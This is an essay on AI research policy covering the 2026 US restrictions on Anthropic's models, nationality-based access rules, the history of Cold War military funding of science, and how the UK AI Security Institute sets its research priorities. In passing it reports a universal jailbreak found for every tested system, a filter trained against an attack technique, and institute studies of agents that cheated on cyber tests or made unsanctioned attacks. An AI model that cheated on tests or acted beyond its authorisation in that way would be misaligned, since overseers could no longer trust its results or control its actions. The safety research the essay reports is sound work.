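On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says the recipients included major companies and government agencies. The exemption covered foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed under the original restriction, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). GovCon Wire cited a report that the Commerce Department had not given its criteria.

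Lutnick had in effect replaced a test of nationality with a test of employer. A Chinese engineer at a listed company could use Mythos 5, while a British scientist at an unlisted university could not. Even a listed university would have had to work out whether a foreign doctoral student on a fellowship counted as an "employee".

The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic sought permission to add others.

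The clearest documented effect is on Anthropic's own researchers. The company's foreign staff, presumably including some safety researchers, could not lawfully use Mythos 5 for two weeks or Fable 5 for 18 days. Anthropic has not said how many people were affected or which projects stopped. The IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that the British MP Al Carns said British researchers had been studying the model when a foreign government switched it off, but Carns named no project. AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so at least that work was complete.

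An 18-day interruption could take up most of the time available for a pre-release test. It could also make a company hesitate to put a foreign researcher in charge of its next test.

### How many researchers a citizens-only rule would exclude

In July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to a figure from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The same article reports that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

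An equally specific figure for Britain is harder to find, but the Higher Education Statistics Agency reports that foreign citizens made up about a third of all academic staff at British universities in the early 2020s. The share among AI researchers is probably higher, since engineering and computing departments recruit heavily from abroad.

The American 70% is not the share who lack citizenship, because many immigrants have naturalised. If s is the share from abroad and c is the proportion of those who have become citizens, a citizens-only rule leaves

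team remaining = N × (1 − s × (1 − c))

For a team of 20 with s = 0.7, the rule leaves six people if none of the foreign-born members have naturalised and 13 if half have. The table shows a hypothetical team between these two cases, with six American-born members, five naturalised citizens, four green card holders and five visa holders, of whom three are Chinese and two British.

| Rule | Members who can start at once | Share lost or delayed |
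|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | 11 | 45% |
| All foreign persons barred, as in June 2026 | 15 | 25% |
| Licence needed for Chinese citizens but not British ones | 17 | 15% |
| Individual vetting that rejects one member | 19 | 5% |

The last row does not include the time vetting takes, which can be considerable. A British team of 20 with the average share of foreign academics would lose about seven people under a citizens-only rule. The damage also depends on who leaves. If one of the Chinese researchers is the only person who can read the model's internal states, losing 15% of the team could end the project.

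### What the China Initiative did to scientists

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft for China. In late 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants in 77 cases. The program officially targeted individuals, but almost 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the academics were charged with failing to disclose Chinese funding or posts.

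The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ran a parallel campaign. By early 2023 it had questioned universities about 246 scientists, and 103 of them had lost their jobs, according to *Science*.

Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues (2024) measured the wider effect in *The Impact of U.S.–China Tensions on U.S. Science* by following more than 100,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the NIH investigations began, the first group's output fell relative to the second's, and the fall was clearer after accounting for citations. The comparison helps rule out causes that affected all international collaboration equally. It cannot fully separate the effect of the investigations from that of the pandemic,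 which disrupted work with China differently from work with other countries.

Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire*. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had won federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. Frightened scientists were probably more likely to respond, so these percentages may be too high for the whole group.

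Changes in authors' affiliations show actual moves. A related analysis, which Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions summarised in 2024, counted 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who started their careers in the United States and left between 2010 and 2021. Departures rose by 75% after the initiative began. China was also offering better laboratories and salaries in those years, so the initiative can't account for the whole rise.

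Together, the studies provide good evidence that the investigations reduced some scientists' work in the United States and probably drove some of them away. The size of the effect is much less certain, and none of the three studies covered AI safety. Most of the scientists who gave up on federal grants had not been accused of anything. The studies suggest that investigations of individuals can work like a nationality rule when nearly everyone investigated shares one background.

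### Espionage and risk-based vetting

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want the government to treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. In one case, Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked at Google, copied hundreds of confidential files about its AI computing systems while setting up a company in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

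It is possible to improve security without excluding foreigners, but there is a serious argument for excluding them. Chinese law obliges citizens to assist the intelligence services, and officials can threaten a researcher's parents in China. An honest person with a clean record may still give in to this pressure, and no background check can reliably predict who will.

Foreign governments put pressure on people through their relatives, and family ties survive naturalisation. A citizens-only rule admits an American whose parents live in Shanghai and excludes a Canadian with no connection to China. It would also have served the wartime atomic bomb project badly. Although it would have kept out Klaus Fuchs, a naturalised Briton who spied for the Soviet Union, it would have admitted Theodore Hall, a New Yorker who did the same. The rule would have excluded Enrico Fermi too, because he was still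 an Italian citizen when he built the first reactor.

In the Just Security article, Khawam and Schnabel argue for individual vetting. They start from technology control plans, which defence contractors and universities have long used to set out who may see controlled information and on what conditions. For most staff, an AI company would check only immigration status and official lists. It would ask people who use unreleased models or run tests of weapons knowledge about travel, money and continuing contacts in certain countries. The few who could move the weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. The company would also log staff's questions to internal models and the replies, which might catch a thief of any nationality.

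Unlike a nationality rule, this matches the burden to the harm a person could do. It also fits the White House's August 2026 science strategy, which promised to attract and keep foreign talent in security fields (Graham, 2026, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*). The Quincy Institute, which favours restraint in foreign policy, concedes that theft is a real risk but argues that nationality bans drive talent elsewhere and speed up China's progress. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that researchers whom the government refuses to fund on security grounds can take their ideas abroad.

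Those who stress espionage have not yet shown how much theft a nationality rule would prevent. To estimate this, they would need to know how many thieves were foreign employees and how many were citizens or outside hackers. They also need to account for the work that excluded researchers would have done, including work on securing the models.

Khawam and Schnabel offer no evidence of how often their checks would catch a spy or reject an innocent person. Questions about foreign contacts will also affect people born in China most, so the results could resemble those of a nationality rule. The two approaches partly overlap for Chinese citizens anyway, because no general licence exception covers them and the separate rules on weapons information set a policy of refusing them licences. Khawam and Schnabel accept that companies would probably have to exclude Chinese citizens from some tests of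 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge.

They would like the government to help with vetting, and suggest that officials keep sensitive intelligence to themselves and give the company only a recommendation about access. The company would then not have to show candidates a counterintelligence report, as Californian law may otherwise require. But a security agency could also exclude a researcher for reasons that neither the researcher nor the employer could examine.

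The plan covers employees, whom a company can question, monitor and dismiss. A visiting academic or a grant holder in Leeds doesn't work for the company, so someone else would have to run the checks, pay for them and hear appeals. An access intermediary could do this if developers agreed to accept its decisions.

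## What military funding did to research agendas after 1945

Security agencies can also change research without excluding anyone, by funding some subjects and not others. American university physics after 1945 is a well-documented case, because military agencies paid for nearly all of it and physicists published much of what they found. Historians have disagreed since the 1980s about how much this funding changed physics.

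### How the money reached universities

During the Second World War, the US government bought weapons research from universities under contract. Many scientists expected a civilian foundation to support them after the war, but Congress and President Truman disagreed about who should control it, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) was not created until 1950. In 1946, the Navy's new Office of Naval Research (ONR) received authority to "plan, foster, and encourage scientific research", a mandate quoted in Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*. Professors proposed projects, ONR's scientific staff chose among them, and the professors could usually publish. About half of ONR's research money went to nonmilitary work, mostly at universities, according to Physics Today's *Cold war science*.

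The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime bomb project in 1947, also paid for particle accelerators and student fellowships. Congress required FBI investigations for the fellowships in 1949. The Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. ARPA gave its managers unusual freedom to choose whom to fund.

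The historian of physics Paul Forman calculated that defence agencies paid for 96% of academic research in basic physics in 1949 and 98% in 1954, four years after the NSF was founded (cited in Kaiser 2020, a lecture at MIT). Total funding had grown 25-fold in about 15 years. Forman counted the Atomic Energy Commission as a defence agency, which is fair for its weapons laboratories but more debatable for an accelerator that physicists used to look for new particles.

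Wolfe's *Defending Cold War Science* cites estimates that ONR alone supplied more than three quarters of all federal research money around 1950. That share is hard to reconcile with the commission's large budget and may hold only for open university research. Meanwhile, private foundations that had paid for some physics before the war moved into biology and medicine, so military funding also left physicists with fewer alternatives.

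### Forman, Kevles and the choice of baseline

In 1987 Forman argued that military money had changed the "purposes and character" of American physics as well as its size. His argument has five premises:

1. Military agencies paid for nearly all academic physics.
2. They mainly wanted techniques and devices.
3. Physicists moved towards work of that kind.
4. With different funders, more of them would have tried to understand nature for its own sake.
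5. They did not notice the change, because they had chosen their own projects and believed themselves free.

The first premise is well established, and the history of the laser is consistent with the next two. In 1958 the Office of Naval Research asked Charles Townes, inventor of the maser, the laser's microwave forerunner, to organise a conference on the technological uses of maser physics. According to Physics Today, his committee called it "Quantum Electronics", a name that placed the subject between physics and engineering. *How the military responded to the laser*, also in Physics Today, cites a contemporary assessment that nearly every military research agency was supporting laser work or talking of doing so by the early 1960s.

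The fifth premise is doubtful if applied to everyone. In *Physics, physicists, and security*, Phelps and Pollard (1956) told fellow physicists that much of their working time over the previous 15 years had related to national security. Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech, complained that basic research was living on "crumbs" from weapons programmes. Still, physicists could know who was paying them without seeing how the money had affected their choice of problem.

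Daniel Kevles, another historian, replied in 1990 by disputing the fourth premise, that the military had "seduced" physicists away from a "true basic physics". He argued that physics is whatever physicists do in a given period, so there was no purer version to divert them from. In the abstract of *Cold war and hot physics*, he adds that particle physics, which had little obvious military use, flourished under the same patrons as microelectronics. Military money, in his view, made physics more diverse and tied it into national security research.

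The two historians were partly comparing the same physics with different alternatives. Suppose a department had ten physicists before the war, six working on fundamental questions and four on devices. With military money it grows to 40, of whom 12 work on fundamental questions and 28 on devices. The number doing fundamental work has doubled, but their share has fallen from 60% to 30%. An equally rich civilian funder that kept the old proportions would have supported 24 physicists on fundamental questions. Military funding looks like expansion to someone who compares the 12 with the original six, and like diversion to someone who compares them with the 24.

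So the dispute depends heavily on whether anyone else would have paid for the 40. The NSF had $3.5 million to spend in its first full year, and Congress was generous to physics largely because it feared the Soviet Union. Roger Geiger, a historian of universities, also thought Forman had exaggerated the harm. *Properties and Phenomena* (Weisel 2008) summarises his view that the interests of patrons and scientists "largely coincided" until the late 1960s. Without military money, physics therefore seems more likely to have been much smaller than to have grown as large on civilian funding. But that does not make the military's choice of subjects neutral, and Forman could still be right about the direction of the field.

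Three kinds of evidence could help decide that question: what individual physicists worked on under military contracts, what happened in similar fields with civilian funding, and what happened when the money stopped.

The evidence on individuals is mixed. Joan Bromberg's *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) examines Marlan Scully, who worked on military devices and the foundations of quantum theory at the same time, and whose work on each helped the other. Quantum optics was one of the fields Forman studied, so this case is a good reply to the idea that device work drove out fundamental work. But a study of one unusually productive physicist can't show how most physicists divided their time.

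Kaiser's other work describes a less direct effect. The number of physics doctorates grew about twice as fast after the war as the number in all fields combined, and lecturers in crowded classrooms favoured calculations over discussion of what quantum mechanics means. No military official had to ask for this, because the government wanted many more physicists and calculations were easier to teach and mark.

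CERN, the laboratory that Western European governments founded in 1954, is the obvious civilian-funded comparison. It does no military work and publishes its results, yet its physicists asked much the same questions about particles as Americans funded by the Atomic Energy Commission. This suggests that the commission did not greatly change what particle physicists studied, though the Europeans were partly following the American lead. The comparison is weak evidence about electronics, where Forman's case is stronger.

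Plasma physics, the study of gases so hot that their atoms lose electrons, is a useful test because its funding rose and fell. The commission kept research on fusion power secret from 1951 to 1958. Weisel shows that researchers inside the secret programme discovered a good deal of basic science. At secret meetings in 1955, four Princeton theorists presented a general method for judging whether a plasma is stable, which they published three years later. Physicists spoke more of plasmas in space and industry when fusion money became scarcer in the 1960s, but fusion narrowed the subject again when the money returned in the 1970s. Weisel partly agrees with Geiger, since practical aims often led to basic results, but they also influenced which results people looked for. Much of this pressure came from the search for cheap electricity, so a determined civilian sponsor can probably redirect a field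 in the same way.

### MIT and Stanford

Stuart Leslie broadly agreed with Forman after studying two universities that had grown rich on defence contracts. By the 1950s, he wrote, MIT was "a university polarized around the military". Its Research Laboratory of Electronics, which grew out of the wartime radar project, depended mainly on a joint programme of the armed services and trained thousands of doctoral students. Leslie thought military sponsors virtually directed Stanford's academic programme in the fields he studied. He also argued that students learned their subject on military problems, then carried those problems into companies and other universities.

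Military-funded research at universities was usually open. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) says that practically all universities banned secret work from their campuses after the war, and that the few large secret laboratories were mostly off campus. Stanford was less strict. Leslie's *The Cold War and American Science* says that in 1966, under pressure from staff and students, Stanford's administration admitted that the university's electronics laboratories had been running a CIA-sponsored study of communications and surveillance for eight years.

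Leslie's evidence is good for MIT and Stanford, but he chose extreme cases. A physics department with one Navy contract and no secret laboratory had less reason to reorganise its teaching. Stanford's remedy was to separate from the Stanford Research Institute in 1970, and MIT's was to separate from its missile-guidance laboratory in 1973, but both organisations continued to do defence research.

Some military influence did not appear in contracts. Physics Today's account of Cold War science describes Benjamin Wilson's argument that nonlinear optics, the study of how intense light interacts with matter, grew out of hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. A small group of elite physicists worked on both the secret missile problem and the open science, and carried ideas between them. An outsider who read only their published papers would not have known why the new field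 had appeared.

### The Navy and the ocean

Oceanographers needed ships, so they depended more on a single patron, the Navy, than physicists did. The Navy needed to know how sound travels through seawater so that it could find Soviet submarines and hide its own. Oreskes, in *Science on a Mission* (2021), argues that Navy money created important areas of knowledge and lasting areas of ignorance.

Her book gives many examples of the knowledge that Navy funding produced. Ocean layers where the temperature changes quickly with depth can bend sonar signals, so the Navy paid people to study them. That work led to a major model of deep-water circulation, a subject almost everyone else had ignored. The Navy also paid for Alvin, a small submersible meant for underwater warfare and rescue. Scientists later used it to explore hot springs on the seabed, where animals live without sunlight.

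Marine biology fared much worse. In 1965 Frederick Aldrich, who studied giant squid, proposed using Alvin to look for large deep-sea animals, but sea life was not a priority for the Navy (Science News, *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*). Watkins and Ohnesorge's review of the book (2023) points out that because few people studied marine animals, few were in a position to notice whether naval technology was harming them. Decades later, when oceanographers wanted to measure ocean warming by timing how long sound took to cross the sea, public pressure forced them to first investigate the effect on whales and other marine mammals, which the Navy had given them little reason to study.

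The Navy classified detailed measurements of the seabed and allowed only cleared American citizens to see them. Oreskes argues that this slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates, because scientists could not discuss relevant data openly. Some partly got around the restrictions by publishing the data at a coarser resolution. Marie Tharp and Bruce Heezen of Columbia drew the Atlantic floor as a landscape sketch, partly because they could not publish exact depth contours. The sketch showed the great ridge in the middle of the ocean but was not precise enough for navigating a submarine or checking their measurements.

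Most of the cases in Oreskes's book concern questions that nobody asked or data that nobody could see, rather than inaccurate results. A map of ocean temperatures can be accurate even if the Navy wanted it for hunting submarines. Briscoe, reviewing the book for the journal *Oceanography*, instead takes its thesis to be that a funder's motives probably taint research and make the results untrustworthy. Oreskes's warning about scientists' overconfidence in their own integrity gives that reading some support.

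Oreskes also found reason to doubt scientists' memories. Oceanographers liked to say they had "painted their projects blue", dressing up pure science to get Navy money. She thinks they more often did military work and later described it as pure science. Watkins and Ohnesorge conclude that researchers' statements about their motives are unreliable when one institution controls most of the funding. This supports Forman's fifth premise better than anything in the physics cases. Even so, Alvin, which Aldrich asked for, might not have existed without the Navy.

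### ARPA and early artificial intelligence

ARPA opened an office for computing research in 1962 under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people and computers to work together interactively. ARPA's official interest was command and control, the systems by which commanders receive information and give orders. Licklider interpreted this interest very broadly. He gave large, long-term grants to a few groups he trusted, with little outside review.

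Much early American AI research depended on this money, and the work it funded looks broader than a weapons programme. The money supported Marvin Minsky's group at MIT, John McCarthy's at Stanford and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's in Pittsburgh, as well as Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could plan its own route around a room. The same office paid for time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once, and for the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet.

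ARPA narrowed the research agenda through its choice of whom to fund. The groups it favoured mostly tried to program reasoning as the manipulation of symbols. Frank Rosenblatt, who was building machines that learned by adjusting the strength of connections between artificial neurons, got his early support from another military agency, ONR. Today's frontier models descend from his approach. Work on neural networks dwindled in the United States after Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique in 1969. ARPA's preferences probably made recovery harder, but funding can't explain the whole decline, because Rosenblatt's early machines had real limits and computers were slow.

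Later in the 1970s ARPA's managers became more demanding. George Heilmeier, director from 1975, wanted projects with defined military uses, and the agency let a five-year programme on speech recognition end in 1976 even though one system had met its main targets. Disappointment with results could evidently shrink the field without military control too. Britain's civilian Science Research Council commissioned the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI, and after his critical report of 1973 British universities lost much of their AI funding.

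### The Mansfield Amendment

In November 1969, section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (U.S. Congress, 1969) barred the Defense Department from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The rule is named after Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, although Southwick (1969), in *New U.S. Law May Limit Harvard Defense Research*, attributes it to Senator William Fulbright. Supporters wanted the rule to reduce military influence on universities. Southwick warned that it could end most of Harvard's defence grants, worth $4.2 million a year, because most of them paid for pure research.

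The immediate effect was much smaller. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a review Mansfield had requested, found that the armed services had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects, or 7%. Only 220 of those were using money from that year's budget, and these accounted for $8.8 million, about 2% of the department's research funds, though many would have received more in later years.

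Officials had no common test for what counted as "direct and apparent", so the results were erratic. The Army's headquarters reinstated 14 of 28 projects that its local offices had rejected. In Navy physics, the first reviewers disqualified five of 200 projects, but the final count was 47. The Navy also dropped 14 years of work on preventing tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. During the Vietnam War, the Air Force disqualified research on rabies in Southeast Asia and studies of birds colliding with aircraft.

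ARPA disqualified none of its projects under the amendment, having interpreted the law more broadly than the services did and used fewer levels of review. GAO questioned several of ARPA's social science projects, including one that had received nearly $9.6 million to develop computer tools for studying behaviour, work that seemed to belong to the NSF. The amendment therefore did not end ARPA's support for AI in 1970, though it may have encouraged the later demands for military relevance.

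Researchers could also keep a project by describing it differently. *Physics Today* reported in February 1970 that some feared they would have to tell student protesters that work they had previously called pure was militarily relevant, and defend it on those terms. Others welcomed the prospect of less military influence. According to Glantz and Albers's *Department of Defense R&D in the University*, the amendment forced the department to explain the military purpose of its research more carefully. A project list from 1971 could therefore look more military than one from 1969 even if the scientists were doing the same experiments.

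The strict rule lasted one budget year, but officials applied it beyond its terms. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* reported that they were also stopping projects funded with money from earlier years. In October 1970 Congress loosened the rule, requiring only that research have, in the Defense Secretary's opinion, a "potential relationship" to a military function. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970) set the same test for research that contractors initiated themselves and charged to the government. The NSF asked for a larger budget to support good projects that other agencies had dropped, which GAO thought desirable.

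### What economists have measured

The larger cuts came over the next few years. Defence funding of university research fell by nearly two thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered, according to *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026). The services' first review had affected only about 2% of that year's funds, so the amendment's wording can't account for most of the decline. Gross and colleagues attribute the cuts to wider political pressures.

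Researchers compared scientists and fields that had relied on defence money with those that had not. Young scientists with defence funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, often for industry, and some patented more. But overall, universities produced fewer doctorates and less research, and innovation that drew on science declined in the related technologies. Defence patents that built on science also fell in the most exposed areas, after an initial rise.

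This is the best evidence on what happened when the money stopped, and it mostly supports Kevles and Geiger. A large number of physicists left university science when their military contracts ended. If the contracts had simply been keeping them from better work, many should have turned to that work instead. But a sudden cut is a poor guide to what would have happened if civilian agencies had funded the research from the beginning, and counts of patents and doctorates don't measure whether the remaining scientists asked better questions.

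*America, Jump-Started* (2023), an earlier study by two of the same economists, Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, supports part of Forman's case. It examines the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, a civilian-run agency that paid for radar and many other military technologies. The study compares counties and technologies that received more of the agency's support with those that received less. Counties that received more support were still producing more patents until at least the 1970s, and American invention as a whole shifted towards the technologies the agency had funded. About five years of spending thus changed the direction of research for decades. However, the study measures patents, and a shift in patents need not mean a similar shift in basic physics.

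*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, examines whether defence money displaces private research. Governments may fund industries that are already growing, which would distort a simple comparison. The researchers therefore used changes in national defence spending, which often follow wars and political events, to predict how much government research money each industry would receive. Across industries in wealthy countries, a 10% rise in government-funded research led to about 4.3% more privately funded research. If the government was spending $100 million in an industry and companies $200 million, an extra $10 million of public money would bring in about $8.6 million of private money.

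That is good evidence against the fear that military research merely takes scientists whom companies would otherwise have employed. It does not settle Forman's complaint, since companies may have spent the extra money on subjects the military had already chosen. The study also concerns research by businesses, whose aims differ from those of a university physics department.

### One funder among several, and a sole controller of access

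Even when defence agencies paid for 98% of academic physics, the money came from several separate funders. A physicist whom the Navy turned down could try the Air Force, the Army or the Atomic Energy Commission, and after 1950 the NSF. If each of three funders independently rejects 70% of proposals, a proposal has a 34% chance of being rejected by all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), compared with 70% if there is only one funder. The advantage shrinks if all three want the same thing, as they often did with lasers, but Rosenblatt's support from ONR shows that different preferences within the military could affect which research was funded.

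Funding is often easier to replace than access. After the Mansfield Amendment, the NSF could take over a mathematician's grant, and the mathematician could continue working on the same problem. But nobody could give Aldrich a substitute for the submersible Alvin, or give an uncleared geologist the equivalent of the Navy's measurements without repeating years of surveys. Access to a closed AI model is similarly hard to replace. A foundation can fund a research group generously, but if the developer or a security agency won't let the group use the model, the group can only spend the money on studying something else.

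A funder has more power over the long-term supply of researchers than someone who controls access to a model, because the funder pays for their training and can create new fields. If it withdraws, people change careers and laboratories lose skills that take years to rebuild, as happened in the 1970s. Someone who controls access can stop a project overnight but can also let it resume the next day, provided that somebody has kept paying the researchers.

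## How national security questions get priority

An institute with access to a model can answer only some of the questions people have about it. If its testers have ten days before the release, more time testing for hacking leaves less for deception. Every institute therefore needs a rule, called priority here, for dividing scarce model access, staff time, computing and grant money among competing questions. The rule favours security when questions about weapons or cyber-attacks get resources that would otherwise have gone to other questions, or get them sooner.

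According to *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025), the AI Security Institute (AISI) considers three criteria when setting research priorities: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it worse, and whether a government research body is best placed to reduce it. A risk can therefore meet the first criterion without any link to national security. But the agenda doesn't weight the criteria or include figures for the staff or testing days each subject gets.

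### Reserves, queues and tailored proposals

The simplest form of priority is reserved capacity, where an institute sets aside a fixed share of its time or money for security questions. If the institute publishes that share, outsiders can at least see how much is left for other work.

An institute can instead move security questions to the front of the queue whenever they arrive, without setting anything aside for them. If a new model arrives every few weeks and the hacking tests start again each time, an experiment on persuasion may never reach the front. Security tests sometimes go first even when no security agency is involved. AISI had more than 80 automated hacking tests by May 2025, and such tests can run quickly in the few days before a release, when experiments with human volunteers are harder to fit in.

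Applicants can also prioritise national security questions themselves, by guessing what a funder wants and writing their proposals to match. The Alignment Project, the largest grant programme at the AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how this could happen. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes the programme's two main research questions in terms of risks to "our collective security". When applicants asked whether data privacy was in scope, AISI answered that it was, if linked to AI safety and security risks. AISI researchers reviewed the first-stage proposals, then typically spent three weeks helping shortlisted applicants refine them. A separate panel assessed the final versions.

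A researcher who studies racial discrimination could have tailored a proposal to the project's research agenda. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science*, part of that agenda, the prejudices and blind spots of the people who rate a model's answers can distort its training. A study of prejudiced raters would fit that topic well, but it would not show whether a released model treats job applicants unfairly, which may be what the researcher first wanted to find out. Such tailoring is hard to measure because researchers never submit the original proposal, so there is no rejection to count.

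### A hundred testing days

A hypothetical institute has 100 days of testing to allocate. On its own, it would spend 50 on cyber, biological and chemical questions, 30 on alignment, and 10 each on persuasion and bias. If a security body gets it to reserve 70 days for the cyber, biological and chemical questions, the other three subjects split the remaining 30 in the same proportions as before.

| Case | Total days | Cyber, biological, chemical | Alignment | Persuasion | Bias |
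|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reservation | 100 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 70 days reserved | 100 | 70 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Security money doubles capacity, 70% reserved | 200 | 140 | 36 | 12 | 12 |
| The same, but ministers exclude bias | 200 | 140 | 45 | 15 | 0 |

With 70 of 100 days reserved, alignment, persuasion and bias each get 40% less time. The effect on research could be greater than 40%, because if a persuasion experiment needs at least eight days to produce a usable result, it can't be done in an allocation of six.

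When security money doubles the capacity, the three subjects' combined share still falls from 50% to 30%, but their time rises from 50 days to 60. Someone who looked only at shares would see displacement where every subject had gained. The total capacity at which the other subjects break even is

T = B / (1 − r)

where B is the number of days they would have had without the security body, and r is the reserved share. Here T is 50 ÷ 0.3, or about 167 days. Below that, security work displaces the rest, and above it everyone gains.

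The baseline, B, is hard to determine. If a civilian ministry would have paid for the extra 100 days anyway, B is 100, and the 60 days that remain fall 40 short. Forman and Kevles disagreed about military funding of physics partly because they chose different baselines. Extra capacity does not help research on a subject that ministers have ruled out.

### AISI's published research

The AI Security Institute's blog listed 97 posts between February 2024 and 26 October 2026, 25 of them from before the institute changed its name in February 2025. The table counts each post once, by the main question in its title and summary. The loss of control category includes alignment, monitoring AI systems, and agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) doing things nobody asked for. Grant announcements count as news.

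| Main subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 1 | 9 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 0 | 2 |
| Crime | 0 | 3 |
| Safeguards against misuse and tampering | 1 | 6 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 17 |
| Effects on people and society | 1 | 7 |
| Bias and discrimination | 0 | 0 |
| Methods, tools and mixed subjects | 12 | 16 |
| News, partnerships and plans | 9 | 12 |

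Only four of the earlier posts had a single clear subject, so comparing percentages before and after would be almost meaningless. Of the 44 later posts with a clear subject, 20 (45%) concerned hacking, weapons, crime or safeguards, 17 (39%) loss of control, and seven (16%) effects on people and society.

Some of these classifications are debatable. Five of the posts on loss of control also involve hacking, including one on agents that cheat in cyber tests and three on agents that made unsanctioned attacks. Moving those five to the security group would raise its share to 57%. The AI Security Institute files a post on AI-enabled crime under "societal resilience", so a count by the institute's own team labels would make the social research look larger.

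None of the nine hacking posts appeared in the first year after the renaming. They all came between late February and July 2026, so the new name is a poor explanation for them. Adam Beaumont of GCHQ was director throughout those months, which fits the suspicion that an intelligence official would favour cyber work. But AISI also found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and in April it published a special evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It would probably have published more on hacking that spring even under a director with no intelligence background.

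Social research continued under Beaumont. AISI's first paper in *Science*, published in December 2025, studied more than 76,000 people to test what makes conversational AI persuasive (Beaumont 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). In 2026 the institute published studies of flattery by chatbots, whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, and AI's effect on productivity at work. It published only nine posts between Beaumont's return to GCHQ in August and late October, too few to show a change under his successor.

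The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which AISI published in the same month as the persuasion paper, focuses more on security. It draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems and includes a section on loss of control. Beaumont's summary highlights rapid progress in cyber, biology, chemistry and software engineering, along with better safeguards. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets round a model's refusals, for every system they tested.

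AISI also does more security work than its publications show. It wrote in its agenda that it could not publish the full scope of its methods and aims, and it left out the details of its research on dual-use science, which includes chemical and biological risks. Those risks were the main subject of only two posts, both from October 2026, although AISI was already testing models for them in May 2024. It had its 80 hacking tests almost a year before its run of posts on hacking. Beaumont also mentions exercises and briefings with national security partners, which need not produce a paper. If AISI had one unpublished security project for every published one, security would make up 63% of its single-subject work, and the social share would be 11%.

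### Where the grant money went

AISI has run three grant programmes for outsiders, and their subjects differ much more than the blog posts do.

| Programme | Call opened | Awards | Money | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | October 2024 | 20 | £4 million in the first phase | Mostly effects on work, public services, privacy and information |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | No public total | £5 million | Safeguards, control, alignment, societal resilience |
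| Alignment Project | July 2025 | 60 | £27 million | Alignment and control |

The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the 20 systemic grants by title. Fourteen concern the use of AI in places such as hospitals, courts and workplaces, or its effects on privacy and misinformation. Four are about how AI agents decide and interact, and two are about the technical security of AI systems. None has weapons or discrimination in its title. AISI announced these awards after it was renamed, but it had already designed the programme and opened the call, so the awards are better evidence of its priorities before the renaming than after it.

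Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the government had earmarked £8.5 million for the systemic grants, with further phases to follow the first £4 million. The AI Security Institute (AISI) grants page mentions only the 20 projects and says that applications have closed. When unsuccessful applicants asked whether they could reuse their proposals, AISI encouraged them to try the Alignment Project. A team that had applied to study AI in local government would have had to change its subject substantially to fit that programme.

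It is less clear whether the Challenge Fund gives priority to national security. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* described it as focusing on areas critical to national security. Yet its four priorities, as given in My Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*, include societal resilience, and three of them are ordinary topics in AI safety research. Without a list of awards, outsiders cannot tell how much money went to each priority.

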